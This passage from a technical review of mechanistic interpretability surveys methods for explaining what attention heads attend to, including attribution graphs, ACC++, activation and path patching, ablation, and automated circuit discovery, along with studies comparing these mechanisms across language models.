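A label such as "correct-answer head" is based on a narrow set of prompts. For *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for browsing what a head attends to across a broad collection of text, and used it to re-examine the head that had selected the answer "B". The texts on which this head was most active included dialogues and examples of sentiment classification, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where such content was about to appear, and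 then copied it. Luger and colleagues suspect that this is one general behaviour, but they have not described it precisely enough to test.

Another head has at least three functions. Earlier work found that it helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this cut-off in the attention patterns or the query-key attributions.

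The mixing of information across positions can also hide what a head responds to. One head in the middle layers tends to attend from a country to something that does not belong to it. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, the head's attention from the country was strongest to the foreign city 98% of the time. But in ordinary text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

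A single head may not be the right unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer whose features could each draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that some attention behaviours are spread across heads, though Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Two heads from different model families may therefore both attend to the right tool in a test prompt but have little else in common.

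### Does a substitute model work like the original?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an attribution graph explains a substitute model, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. The error terms do not show that it is faithful, because they make the two models' outputs identical by construction, and only for the prompt they were computed from.

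A simple check is to run the substitute without error terms and count how often its most likely next token matches the original model's. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest transcoder preserved this token in 50% of cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for Qwen3-0.6B. The two figures are not comparable because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, where agreement is harder. The substitute can also match the original's token while computing it differently.

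Interventions are more informative, because researchers can choose a feature from the substitute and measure its effect in the original. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the 18-layer model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. When they made the same change in both models, the responses one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. I therefore trust a graph's individual steps more than a long chain of them.

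The choice of transcoder also affects the replacement score, which is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features, not error terms. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. With the same number of active features, the design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.04 higher than a per-layer counterpart. But a cross-layer feature can hide steps in the original model's computation. For a prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into first-layer features.

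It isn't clear that transcoders are better than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than a version of the model that kept only strongly active neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, and that substitutes built from neurons match the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders do. The neuron-based substitutes include small learned corrections, which might explain why the results differ.

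The objection applies less to query-key attribution, which leaves the attention heads unchanged and uses the autoencoders only to describe their inputs. The terms therefore add up to the true attention score if the autoencoders' errors are included. However, the features may still not be the parts the model actually uses.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training a model with a penalty on the number of attention connections, while holding its prediction loss close to the original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Accounting for 90% of an edge in an attribution graph took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and source positions in the retrained model than in the original. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained GPT-2, and the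 original may solve the same task differently.

### Finding the cause in the original weights

Two methods from 2026 need neither a substitute model nor trained features. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present ACC++, which explains a single attention event: one head attending from one position to another. They begin with the singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix,

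$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ti} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_k \sigma_k\, (\tilde x_t^\top u_k)(v_k^\top \tilde x_i).$$

Each $k$ is a channel with a direction $u_k$ on the query side, a direction $v_k$ on the key side and a strength $\sigma_k$. Franco and colleagues split the state at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components and project each output onto each $u_k$. Every combination of component and channel is a candidate signal. They estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then remove signals, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. They treat the removed signals as the cause of the attention. They do the same on the key side with $v_k$, and repeating the procedure for earlier heads gives a circuit for the whole prompt.

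ACC++ measures the weight after the softmax, so a signal matters only if it favours the chosen token over its competitors. In the example with two tools, a signal that raised both scores equally would not help explain the preference for one of them. Franco and colleagues also handle rotary position encodings by rotating the states before applying the decomposition.

On the task from the previous section, where a model completes a sentence about Mary and John, the average circuit in Google's Gemma-2 2B had 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for the method's predecessor, ACC. Most signals used a single channel. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the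 three.

The circuits depended on the prompt, in different ways for different models. In GPT-2, they fell into two groups according to which of the two names came first. One head that copies the answer was active in both groups but received different signals. Four earlier heads marked the right name as the second item of a pair if it came second, while the copying head relied on more general cues about sentence structure if it came first. Pythia's circuits grouped by the exact wording instead. Researchers may therefore learn little about one prompt template from a circuit found on another, and if they compare two models on a single template, they could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in mechanism.

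ACC++ also has limitations. If an MLP wrote the decisive signal, the trace ends at that MLP and doesn't show what caused it to write the signal. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the descriptions depend on a language model's judgement.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a property that they choose themselves. They collect queries $q$ together with keys that match the query in this property ($k^+$) and keys that do not ($k^-$), keeping other properties as equal as possible. They then compute

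$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^\top\big].$$

Whatever the two kinds of key share cancels out in $\Delta C$. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which the head compares this property, and the number of large singular values shows how many directions it needs. For a list of tools, the matching keys could come from the tool the user needs and the other keys from the remaining tools.

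Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on artificial data with known properties. The method recovered the right number of directions if the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. Otherwise the properties overlapped, and the method could not separate them cleanly.

In Llama 3.1 8B, some attention heads pick out the members of a category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Each of the five main categories needed one direction. Swapping these directions moved only some of the attention, so the heads must use other information too. Other heads find the box that contains a given object. They compare the order of the items in two or three directions and the identity of the object in nine or ten. Swapping both parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. The method can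 also measure how much of each attention score the chosen properties leave unexplained, but it cannot find a property that nobody thought to look for.

### Which models these tools cover

Whether we can explain why a head attends to a particular token depends largely on whether someone has already trained the necessary components for that model. The package *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists models with public transcoders. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs that also replace attention with sparse, readable units and show which feature pairs made each unit attend. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, trained these units for one Qwen3 model.

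| Method | Models |
|---|---|
| Transcoders in *circuit-tracer* | Gemma 2 (2B), Gemma 3 (270M to 27B), Llama 3.2 (1B), Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B), GPT-OSS (20B) |
| Readable attention units (Lin and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Public HeadVis demo (Luger and colleagues) | Gemma 3 1B, some heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B, the multilingual mGPT |
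| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B |

The package's list includes no Mistral, Granite, Pythia or OLMo model. Draye and colleagues considered a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B too expensive to train. The listed models also have different kinds of transcoder. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have per-layer ones, GPT-OSS has a cross-layer one, and Llama 3.2 has both, so a difference between a Qwen3 graph and a GPT-OSS graph could come from the transcoders rather than the models. ACC++ and contrastive covariances avoid this problem because they need only the model's own weights and internal states, but no model in the table has been analyzed with both.

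## Testing a route by changing the model's internal state

An output depends causally on a route if changing only what the route carries, with the rest of the model's state held fixed, changes the output. The methods described so far mostly identify possible routes. To test one, researchers run the model again, overwrite part of its internal state and compare the outputs.

An experiment that changes part of a model's internal state measures the change's total effect if later layers are recomputed, and its direct effect if they are held at their original values. The direct effect can be much larger or smaller than the total effect.

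In the weather example, suppose we want to know why the model names the temperature tool rather than the wind-speed tool. A suitable measure is the logit difference $m$, the logit of the temperature tool minus that of the wind-speed tool at the token where their names first differ.

### Ablation and attention knockout

Ablation removes a component's output. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but later layers may rely on its average value, so zero can be an unusual input for them. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes only the information that varies across those prompts. If every reference prompt asks for a temperature, a head's average output still encodes "temperature", and ablating the head may change nothing. The reference prompts should therefore include requests for both tools.

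If ablating a head lowers $m$, the model was using that head's output, but the result does not show whether the useful part came from the request, the tool's name or the call format.

Attention knockout is more specific. It sets the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights increase to sum to one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced the method for sentences that state a fact. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention from the last position to the sentence's subject in the middle-upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. In the weather prompt, blocking attention from the prediction position to the temperature tool's description would cut the direct route but leave indirect routes through the request open.

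Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used knockout on a problem close to tool choice. Their model, Laya, is an encoder, so its tokens can attend in both directions. It scores a fixed list of options, each with a name and a description, and computes each score at a marker token in front of the option. In 320 questions, they moved every name to another option's description. A fine-tuned Laya picked the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time. When they blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, this fell to 16.2%, while accuracy on unaltered options stayed at 90%. Blocking attention to the question or to the other options had no effect.

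Another version, trained on options with randomised names, followed the misplaced name only 11% of the time. Blocking its attention to the descriptions raised this to 56–58%. So this version still had the route from the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed it.

### Activation patching and how to score it

Activation patching inserts a state from a run on a different prompt, which lets the experimenter choose what information to change. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart. "Temperature" and "wind speed" make a poor pair for this reason. "How warm is it in Paris right now?" and "How windy is it in Paris right now?" line up if the tokenizer turns each adjective into one token. With the first as the clean prompt and the second as the corrupted one, the procedure is:

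1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record $m$.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but insert the stored state at one layer and position. Let the later layers recompute.
4. Record the new $m$, and repeat for other layers and positions.

The usual score is the normalised recovery,

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

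A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose $m$ is 4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that brings it to 1.2 has a recovery of 4.2/7, or 0.6. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, because a patch can move $m$ away from its clean value or past it.

Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Both weather requests need a tool, so this pair cannot reveal the components that determine whether the model calls one. High recovery can also be trivial, because copying the whole residual stream at the prediction position after the last layer restores the clean output in any transformer.

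Top-1 accuracy, which counts how often the right token ranks first, can disagree with the logit difference. In the example above, a patch that moves $m$ from −3 to −0.1 leaves the wrong tool ahead, while one that moves it to 0.1 puts the right tool ahead. Their recoveries are almost the same (0.41 and 0.44), but accuracy is 0 for the first patch and 1 for the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore prefer logit difference for exploratory work, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

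Logit difference can improve even when a patch transfers no information about the request. A patch that breaks the model could make both tools equally likely, moving $m$ from −3 to 0 and scoring 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well. Logit difference also ignores every other token, so $m$ could be high even if the model were about to write something other than either tool's name.

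### Necessary and sufficient components

Patching a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can give different results when two components feed into a third.

| Patch to A alone | Output needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
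|---|---|---|
| Clean state into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Corrupted state into the clean run | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |

If a head can copy a tool's name only after another head has marked the right tool, the two heads follow the pattern in the middle column. Redundant heads follow the pattern in the right-hand column. Patching in only one direction could miss either kind. Sufficiency here also depends on the rest of the corrupted run, which still supplies the tool descriptions, the call format and everything else the two prompts share.

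### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Path patching sends one component's changed output only to chosen recipients, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Interpretability in the Wild* for the indirect-object task from the earlier sections, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model favoured the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80%, presumably because a token that is neither name sometimes ranks first.

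For each head, Wang and colleagues took the output from a sentence with three unrelated names and fed it to the chosen recipients in the original run. The other attention heads kept their original outputs along the way. They worked backwards from the logits, with heads numbered by layer and position, both counted from zero:

1. They patched the path from each head at the last position to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. These name-mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, because those heads normally write against the name they attend to.
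2. They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that mattered. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first one.
3. They patched the paths to the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John". Four more heads stood out. Two duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Two induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", using information that previous-token heads have placed there.

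The earlier heads mainly pass the position of the first "John" to the name movers, not the name itself. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position caused less than 8%.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It kept 87% of the logit difference when every other head's output was replaced by its mean. The circuit also suggested that repeating "Mary" too could make the model fail. GPT-2 wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time after an extra sentence about Mary, compared with 0.4% after an extra sentence about John.

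The circuit did worse on completeness, a test of whether the circuit and the whole model respond alike when both lose the same heads. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference diverge from the model's by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original value. So the circuit must leave out some of what the model can use for this task.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Ablation alone would have made the name movers look almost unnecessary, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads, some of which had behaved quite differently before the ablation.

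*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern for whole layers of attention heads. The compensation is usually partial, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of around 70% from that work. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and later heads make up 70% of the loss, ablating the head lowers the difference by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found imperfect compensation for many heads in the later layers.

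To account for the compensation, researchers can measure a head's direct effect while holding later heads fixed, or remove several similar heads together. Even then, a head's importance may depend on which other heads are active. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Causal Head Gating* for Llama 3 models, where several small sets of heads were each sufficient for the same task.

### Steering and routes the model does not normally use

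Steering adds a direction $v$ to the residual stream, changing $x$ to $x + \alpha v$. For the weather prompt, $v$ could be the average state at the prediction position for temperature requests minus the average for wind requests. If adding $v$ on a wind request makes the model name the temperature tool, this shows that later layers can act on $v$. But without steering, the model may never produce $v$, or may produce it much more weakly. A later section applies steering to the decision to call a tool at all.

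Interventions often produce states that no ordinary prompt would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods and cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Such a state can be harmless if what is unusual about it does not affect later layers, but it can also activate a route that the model does not normally use.

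*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the danger with a network of three hidden units. The first unit follows the input but has no connection to the output. The second feeds the output with a weight of 2 but stays at zero for every input. The third follows the input and feeds the output with a weight of 1, so it alone normally carries the input to the output. If two inputs differ by 1 and we patch only along the direction halfway between the first two units, the difference in the first unit raises the second to 0.5, and the output changes by 1. Patching the third unit would change the output by the same amount, so the experiment appears to have found the mechanism when it has only activated a unit that is normally inactive.

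*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts a case from GPT-2 on the indirect-object task in which patching a single direction in one MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire output raised it by 8%. It is a warning sign when patching part of a layer has much more effect than patching all of it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways, inactive on all their test prompts, in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. They trained an automated search to find a direction whose replacement would change a pronoun from "he" to "she" or vice versa. When the planted pathways produced activity outside the normal range of single units, they were the main cause of 81–100% of the search's successes. Measuring the distance from the edited state to its nearest normal neighbours did not identify the successes that relied on planted pathways,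 which tended to lie closer to normal states than those that used the model's original pathways.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% relied on it in one verb-agreement test, in which Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. Their detector often misses routes in which each unit's activity is normal but the combination is unusual, so the true rates could be higher.

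### A circuit for in-context learning

Tool-using prompts require a model to connect pieces of text that it may never have seen together. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) traces a simple case of this. Each prompt lists up to twelve short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. Gao and Gao studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each model they measured a margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The margin is in nats, and each extra nat multiplies the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about 2.7. The table describes the main attention heads in Qwen3-4B. Before any intervention, that model's margin with twelve examples averaged 0.68 nats.

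| Heads | Layers | Function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers (about 20) | 10–23 | Copy each sentence's class to the label after it | No single head carries more than 5% of the effect |
| Repeat detectors (16) | 1–9 | Register that a label has occurred before | Ablation moves the "labels repeat" signal from 18.3 to −0.3; random heads move it by at most 0.7 |
| Query heads (2) | 22–23 | Write the class of the final sentence | Patching them carries 0.53 of the 1.33 nats from changing that sentence; random pairs carry under 0.05 |
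| Readers (about 90) | Mainly 21–29 | Find labels with a matching class and copy them | Ablating 20 changes the margin by −0.74; random heads, +0.02 |
| Brakes (24) | 22–34 | Write against the most recent label | Ablating all changes the margin by +1.39; random heads, +0.22 |
| Copiers | 30–35 | Turn what the readers collected into logits | Attention in these layers directly adds 0.66 to the margin |

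The route therefore runs from a sentence to its label, then from matching labels to the prediction position. To separate its parts, Gao and Gao patched the keys and values of the eight sharpest reader heads at the label positions. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the patched values moved the margin by −2.16 nats and the patched keys by +0.56, so the values carry the label to copy. When they instead changed the class of one example sentence, the keys moved the margin by −0.55 nats and the values by +0.10, so the keys carry the class to match.

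When no label repeats, the readers put most of their attention on the first token (the attention sink) and copy little. The signal from the repeat detectors lowers the sink's score, so the readers attend more to the labels. Gao and Gao could cause this shift by adding the signal at the prediction position.

No single reader is necessary, since removing the most important one lowers the margin by only 0.09 nats. Backup from other heads is only part of the reason. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so a large margin has to be a sum over many heads. The readers are not interchangeable either, because amplifying three of them could not make up for removing seventeen others.

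Gao and Gao also tested whether the named heads were enough. When they kept 79 heads active at the prediction position and replaced the other heads' outputs with outputs from matched prompts, about 60% of the margin remained. In an earlier version of the test, which used averages over ordinary text as replacements, the margin collapsed whichever heads they kept, and the named heads did no better than random ones.

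The main parts recurred in the other two models, though with different heads and strengths. In Llama, no single head in the upper layers changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but ablating 24 brake heads together raised it by 1.90 nats. The link from the repeat detectors to the answer was less consistent, since ablating the detectors in SmolLM3 raised the margin. The circuit also covers only two classes and short sentences, which is much simpler than choosing from a list of tools.

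### Automated search

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them:

1. Start with the full graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$.
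2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.
5. If the increase is below $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

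The edges that remain form the circuit. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the results depended on the choice of corrupted prompts and measure, and in one case on the order in which ACDC visited the edges.

ACDC needs a new run for every edge, which gets expensive quickly. Qwen3-8B has 68 times as many pairs of heads in different layers as GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the effects at once:

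1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store what each edge carries, $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$.
2. Run one backward pass on the clean prompt to get the gradient of the measure $m$ with respect to each edge.
3. Score each edge by $\left|(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \partial m/\partial e_{\text{clean}}\right|$, averaged over prompt pairs.
4. Keep the $k$ edges with the highest scores.

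The score is a linear approximation of how the output changes as the edge moves from its clean to its corrupted value. On a small model that completes code documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in true patching effects. Edge attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average, and Syed and colleagues recommend using it first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two values. This takes more computation but makes the score depend less on the slope at a single point.

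### Controls

Removing twenty heads may hurt a model regardless of which heads they are, so Gao and Gao compared each group with the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Matching the layers matters because heads near the output can differ systematically from early ones. For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction of the same length.

When 1,152 heads are ranked on one set of prompts, some will rank highly by chance, and their measured effect on those prompts will overstate their true effect. Gao and Gao chose heads on one draw of prompts and measured them on another. Khan and colleagues went further, choosing layers on two kinds of question and testing them on two others, where the knockout cut the share of answers that followed the misplaced name from 75.0% to 19.4%. For tool choice, the equivalent would be to pick heads on weather tools and test them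 on, say, mail and calendar tools.

Matching the prompts in length helps, and so does adding a pair whose answers should agree. When Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin moved by 0.08 nats, compared with 2.87 for a sentence of the other class. The larger effect therefore came from changing the class rather than the wording.

A circuit can still depend on how the researcher built the prompt pairs. To avoid this, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by gradient patterns that persist across paraphrases, without using corrupted prompts. Its rankings matched or beat edge attribution patching on twelve tasks, but only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Seth and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value (zero, mean or resampled output) can also change which search method appears to find the most faithful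 circuit.

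## When two models count as using the same mechanism

Researchers who have traced a route in one model usually want to know whether other models use it too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that this question has no clear answer until we decide which properties two circuits should share. Trott suggests comparing their function, position in the network, time of emergence during training, relations to other components, and location in weight space. For fully trained models, four grades of sameness cover most published claims. The table applies them to two models that both name the temperature tool in the weather prompt.

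| Grade | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Same heads | Head 7 of layer 20 copies the tool's name in both |
| Same kinds of head | Both rely on heads that attend to the right tool's name and copy it, in whatever layer |
| Same algorithm | In both, earlier heads mark the tool that fits the request, and later heads copy the marked name |
| Same functional stages | Both work out what the user wants, then settle on a tool, then produce its name |

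Attention heads can't be matched across models by number, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with their weights, changes their numbers but not the model's output. Even retraining the same design on the same data can put a function in a different layer. Trott compared nine training runs, with different random starting weights, for each of four small Pythia models. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four models, but their layer varied from run to run. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

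### Kinds of head, algorithms and stages

Some kinds of attention head appear in more than one model. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) matches each head's attention pattern to a short program, and finds the same basic positional patterns in the earliest layers of four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. But heads with the same pattern may copy different content, and a model can have a kind of head without relying on it for the task being studied.

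To compare algorithms, one would normally have to work out both of them first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid this step:

1. For each model, alter some components outside its circuit for the task. The resulting variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Record the internal states of the models and their variants on the same task. Two sets of states count as close if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error.
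3. Give each model a score of 1 if it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat this $n$ times, add up all the scores to get $s$, and compute $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If each model is always closer to its own variants, $s$ is $2n$ and the result is 0. If the comparisons come out at chance, $s$ is about $n$ and the result is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. The score averaged 0.43 among four algorithms that sort the list and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task (completing the sentence about Mary and John), it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies that traced one circuit across Pythia models of several sizes and a different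 one in GPT-2. I would not treat the score as a pure measure of the algorithm, though, because models that share training text and a tokenizer may have similar internal states for other reasons.

Models agree most when they are compared by functional stage. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines prompts with a conditional rule, which require the model to check a condition and answer accordingly. The check happens about 60% of the way through the layers in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and between layers 23 and 27 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The models differ more in how soon the answer becomes readable after the check, which takes at most two layers in Gemma 3 4B and seven in Qwen3-8B.

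*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied a longer task, in which Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models derive new facts step by step from a list of facts and rules. Activation patching identified the heads that read the facts and rules, and the heads that decide which fact or rule to use next. In all four models, the reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the deciding heads, and the decisions followed the same order. Removing about 3% of the heads brought accuracy on individual reasoning steps close to zero, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it much less.

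Yet the models divided this work differently. In Llama, some heads read several kinds of information, such as facts, rules and the conditions of rules. In the Qwen models, the heads with several jobs were mostly deciding heads. So these models have the same stages, but removing a fact-reading head would probably disrupt the reading of rules more in Llama than in Qwen.

A transformer has to read a rule before it can use it, so every model reads before it decides. Comparing the depth of each stage is a more demanding test of whether two models use the same mechanism, and the depths do not always match. *What, Where, and How* (2026) locates the representation of code structure in early layers of a DeepSeek model and in late layers of a Qwen model.

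### Four tasks in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of kinds of attention head, across three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE 1B-7B resembles OLMo in design and training data, but it is a mixture of experts, which means each layer has several MLPs (the experts) instead of one. A learned router picks eight of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so only about one billion of the model's seven billion parameters are active for any token.

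Xu tested three tasks besides the indirect-object task. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years with a later year. In the successor task, it continues a series such as the days of the week. In the binding task, it reads where two people live and then names one person's city. For each task, Xu picked groups of heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from replacing random heads in the same layers. The table gives the main result for each task and model, in percentage points of top-1 accuracy.

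| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads reading the start year, −69 | Heads reading the start year, −1 (logit difference −2.0) | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Successor heads, −38; previous-token heads, −28 | Successor heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
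| Binding | Heads reading the city, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cells share a main cause with the same effect size. The contrast is sharpest on the indirect-object task, where removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's 90% accuracy by 82 points but raised OLMo's by 6 points and OLMoE's by 26. General damage does not explain Pythia's loss, because removing the same heads did not lower its accuracy on the greater-than task and lowered it by only 6 points on binding.

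However, the binding task is nearly an exception. Removing previous-token heads eliminated 32 of OLMo's 79 accuracy points and 38 of OLMoE's 91, about 41% in each model. Whether these two results count as the same depends on how much difference in effect size one allows.

Other kinds of head can still matter when the main cause differs between models. S-inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and work against it, mattered on the indirect-object task in all three models. Removing them lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo. In OLMoE, accuracy hardly changed, but the logit difference between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Pythia also relied on its name movers in combination with these heads. Removing the name movers alone raised its accuracy by 7 points, but removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and gave the wrong name the higher logit on average. I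 therefore read Xu's results as partial agreement between the models in the kinds of head they use, with large differences in how much each kind matters.

The positive number in the table comes from attention sinks. Four of the five heads that Xu had selected for Pythia's binding task attend mainly to the first token, and removing the five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. After Xu excluded such heads from the selection, removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points, which suggests that the group is a real part of the mechanism. The same filter failed in OLMo, where 78% of all heads attend mainly to the first token and some of these did the binding, so a selection rule that works in one model family can discard the mechanism in another.

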